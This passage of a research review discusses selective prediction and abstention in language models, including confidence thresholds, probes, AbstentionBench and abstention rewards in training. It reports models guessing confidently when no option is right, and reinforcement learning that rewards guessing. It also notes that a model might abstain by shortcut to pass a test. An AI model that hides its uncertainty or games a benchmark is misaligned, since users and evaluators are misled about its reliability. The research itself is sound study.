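Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a model falls short of an ideal selector, which gives all the model's right answers before any wrong ones. In the invented example, the model is right 840 times, so the ideal selector could answer 800 questions without an error. The confidence threshold is 87.5% accurate at that coverage, 12.5 points below the ideal. At the detector's coverage of 85%, the ideal accuracy is 840/850, or 98.8%, and the detector's is 90.6%, about 8 points lower.

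They trace such gaps to five sources: inherently uncertain labels, a model too weak for the task, a poor ranking of answers by reliability, a small sample, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data. Shortcuts mainly affect the ranking, and the effect becomes visible when the data changes.

Recalibration usually doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence. Suppose an engineer lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.875 on all 800 questions with a cue. The model is now perfectly calibrated on these questions, since it answers 700 of them correctly, but the 100 questions with misleading cues still have the same score as the 700 with harmless ones. A user who requires 90% accuracy would reject all 800 answers, including the 700 correct ones.

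Experiments on image classifiers support this. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides a model's raw scores by a constant. It improved calibration on a set of small photos but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it could change the order of the answers. The gap widened when they corrupted the images more heavily, and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital outside its training data.

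Semantic entropy is a natural alternative to answer probability for language models, but it misses errors that a model repeats in every sample. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a system that must keep its error rate below a set limit, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual and medical questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined almost every question.

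Adding a probe that predicts correctness from the model's activations lowered this floor. On trivia questions, many of Qwen3 4B's right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but the probe gave them different scores. The probe did better than entropy with Qwen (an AUC of 0.89 against 0.84) but worse with Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.88). Combining them generally worked best, except on the hardest medical questions, where the probe did not reliably improve on semantic entropy.

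A correctness probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong. If a cue always led to the right answer in those examples, they would give the probe no basis for flagging answers that rely on it. A good result on similar questions therefore does not show that the probe would detect reliance on a shortcut.

An external threshold can also fail when the questions change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* had language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rate whether their own answers were correct, then used labelled examples to convert the ratings into probabilities. It reports that when the labels came from the trivia set TriviaQA, a threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers on PopQA, another set of factual questions, and scored worse than never answering. With the datasets reversed, the system erred on the side of caution.

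### AbstentionBench and newer models

The largest tests of abstention use questions that a model should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, containing over 35,000 questions in total, and tested 20 models. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Others omit necessary details or leave unclear what the user wants. In one, the user gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

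The main measure is the share of such questions on which the model abstains. A model can abstain by refusing, stating uncertainty, or saying that something is missing. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100% on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average rate.

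Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training made abstention worse, with an average drop of 24%. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. Raising one model's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

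Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of training, which helps to locate the cause. Training on example responses and then on preferences between responses mostly improved abstention, although the first stage made it worse on questions with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. The usual reward in that stage gives no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only increase the reward.

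All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer open models show a similar pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1, on samples from AbstentionBench and a set of mathematics problems with a missing number. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas their ordinary counterparts were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged 24 of the questions.

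The models' reasoning identified the missing information within about its first quarter, then continued. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point. Correct abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with how those benchmarks make questions unanswerable.

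Leading commercial models now vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions included an option to abstain.

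When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. Terra therefore chose a wrong option in at least 88% of its responses when no option was right.

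Astra's high rate may not be a fault. The models had no access to the research papers, so a model that did not know a finding had good reason to abstain in both versions. Astra was also the most accurate on the questions it answered. The paired versions are still useful, because a model that had become more reluctant to answer anything would look just as cautious on a test with only unanswerable questions.

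### What unanswerable questions leave untested

None of these tests measures whether a model abstains when a shortcut leads it to a wrong answer. Suppose a tester adds 500 unanswerable questions to the 1,000 in the invented example, and the model declines 450 of them. The model would score 90% on abstention and still make all 100 shortcut errors.

Kamath and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that detecting an unanswerable question is a different task from detecting an error in one's own answer. A model that detects that a question omits the dog's weight may still fail to detect that it 
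relied on a familiar keyword instead of a step of reasoning.

A model could even use a shortcut to pass the test. Kirichenko and colleagues made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so a model trained on such examples might learn to abstain when a problem is short. This worry is reasonable because Wagner found that the wording of questions in another benchmark was enough to nearly separate the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones.

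### Abstention that follows the wording

If models could tell when they were likely to be wrong, stating the penalty for an error should be enough to make them abstain when appropriate. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this with 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. The prompt allowed abstention and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At every penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and had error rates above 10%. With a penalty of 100 points, a model that is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question by answering and none by abstaining.

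Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect abstention far more than changes in the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* covers 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was 55% when the prompt permitted it without stating a threshold, and 9% when the prompt asked for a brief reply.

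Training did not remove this sensitivity. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model still did not consistently follow the stated threshold, answering 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but at least 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. A user who only wanted short replies could therefore have disabled the safeguard without knowing it.

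Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention with a prompt that described when a model should not answer, and the models did not become much more likely to decline sound questions. They doubt that such a prompt improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty. A prompt that lists missing details and false premises as reasons to abstain also does not help a model with a misleading cue.

### Rewarding abstention in training

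Mohamadi and colleagues moved the penalty from the prompt into the training reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues had proposed the same marking scheme for tests. A penalty of λ corresponds to a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

On logic puzzles, a small Qwen3 model trained without a penalty answered about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, the share of wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

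The results on competition-style mathematics show the trade-off more clearly. The share of correct answers at λ = 10 can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Compared with training without a penalty, the mild penalty prevented about five errors for every right answer it lost, while the severe one lost about three right answers for every error it prevented. The severe penalty still makes sense if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. On that scale, the model trained with the severe penalty scores about 0.35 per question, compared with 0.25 for the mild penalty and −0.25 for no penalty.

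Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points as the penalty increased, while the rates of separately trained models differed by 34 points over the same range of penalties.

Rewarding abstention can also go wrong during training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small navigation network a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward for retreating to a safe square. With an intermediate reward of 0.3 or more, the network soon learned to retreat every time. The training signal then faded because the network almost never tried for the goal and so had almost no successes to learn from.

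Their remedy maximizes a different quantity,

(1 − *f*) log P(success) + *f* log P(no error),

where *f* sets how much weight to give to avoiding errors. A logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a model that always abstains still gets a strong push to attempt the task. Arora and colleagues used this to train small language models on mathematics, with the desired level of caution described in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 points. One model could therefore serve several levels of caution, which Mohamadi and colleagues had found hard to achieve.

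The AIME result is impressive, but these problems suit abstention unusually well. If the model never abstained at its least cautious setting, it answered about 21% of them correctly there, so declining every problem would have removed all the errors and lowered the success rate by about 21 points.

### Better answers or better abstention

A lower error rate after abstention training doesn't prove that the model has learned when to abstain, because training can also improve its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. If *k* is the coverage and *r* is the error rate when the original model answers everything, the error rate among the answers given is

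*r*/*k* − *A* − *D*(1 − *k*)/*k*.

*A* is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *D* is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong. The shortcut detector in the invented example changes no answers, so *A* = 0. It withholds 150 answers, 80 of them wrong, so *D* = 0.53, and the formula gives 0.188 − 0.094 = 9.4%, as in the table. For the confidence threshold, *D* is only 0.30.

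Matching coverage also makes that comparison fairer. To answer 850 questions, the threshold policy would have to answer 50 more of the questions without a cue, and would get about 15 of them wrong. It would then make about 115 errors, compared with the detector's 80.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL rewards right answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1, the same values as Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1. After training, 84.3% of abstentions fell on questions that the original model would have got wrong. Withholding the original model's answers according to their probabilities achieved 59.5%, while semantic entropy achieved 84.6% without training. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average *A* of about 5%.

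They then trained models only to answer correctly and left abstention to an external check. With a probe as the check, the error rate at the same coverage averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is modest, and TruthRL did slightly better on two of the three models. But the external threshold is much easier to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention from −0.5 to 0.5 should move its ideal confidence threshold from 25% to 75%, yet coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. The wider range of penalties in Reinforced Hesitation had a much larger effect, though on different tasks.

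Training that improves a model's answers may not reduce its shortcut errors. If the model in the invented example learned to answer correctly all 200 questions that have no cue, its error rate would fall from 16% to 10%, but every remaining error would be a confident mistake caused by the cue.

A reward for abstention might not help with those errors either. If the model can't tell misleading cues from helpful ones, answering the 800 questions with a cue earns 700 − 100λ, which is positive for any penalty λ below 7. Answering the 200 questions without a cue earns 140 − 60λ, which turns negative at a penalty of about 2.3. As the penalty rises, the model would therefore learn to abstain first on the questions without a cue. It would keep using the shortcut on the other 800 until the penalty passed 7, and then abstain on all of them. If the cue never misled during training, no penalty would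 make the model give up the shortcut.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here measures a language model's unflagged errors on out-of-distribution inputs with and without concept-level abstention. BEARS improved concept calibration on unfamiliar sums, but it was tested on small image models that did not abstain. Twin Worlds made language models decline more unsupported questions, but it tests their dependence on names and does not estimate their uncertainty about concepts. Kamath and colleagues measured abstention on unfamiliar data, but based it only on confidence in the answer.

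These studies also lack evidence from deployed systems. Wilcox et al. and Mohamadi et al. tested commercial models, but on benchmark questions rather than questions from real users, so their results cannot show how often people receive a wrong answer without a warning in ordinary use.

Researchers could use the paired design of the Arctic test to make the missing comparison between abstaining when confidence in the answer is low and abstaining when uncertainty about the concepts is high. Each pair would contain two answerable questions about the same concepts, one with a helpful cue and one with a misleading cue, and the model could abstain on either. Researchers would run the model once with each threshold, set so that it answers the same share of questions both times. They would then count the wrong answers it gave without a warning and the right answers it withheld.

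Such a test would need many misleading cases. With only 100, as in the invented example, a detector that caught 80 would have an estimated success rate of 80%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points.
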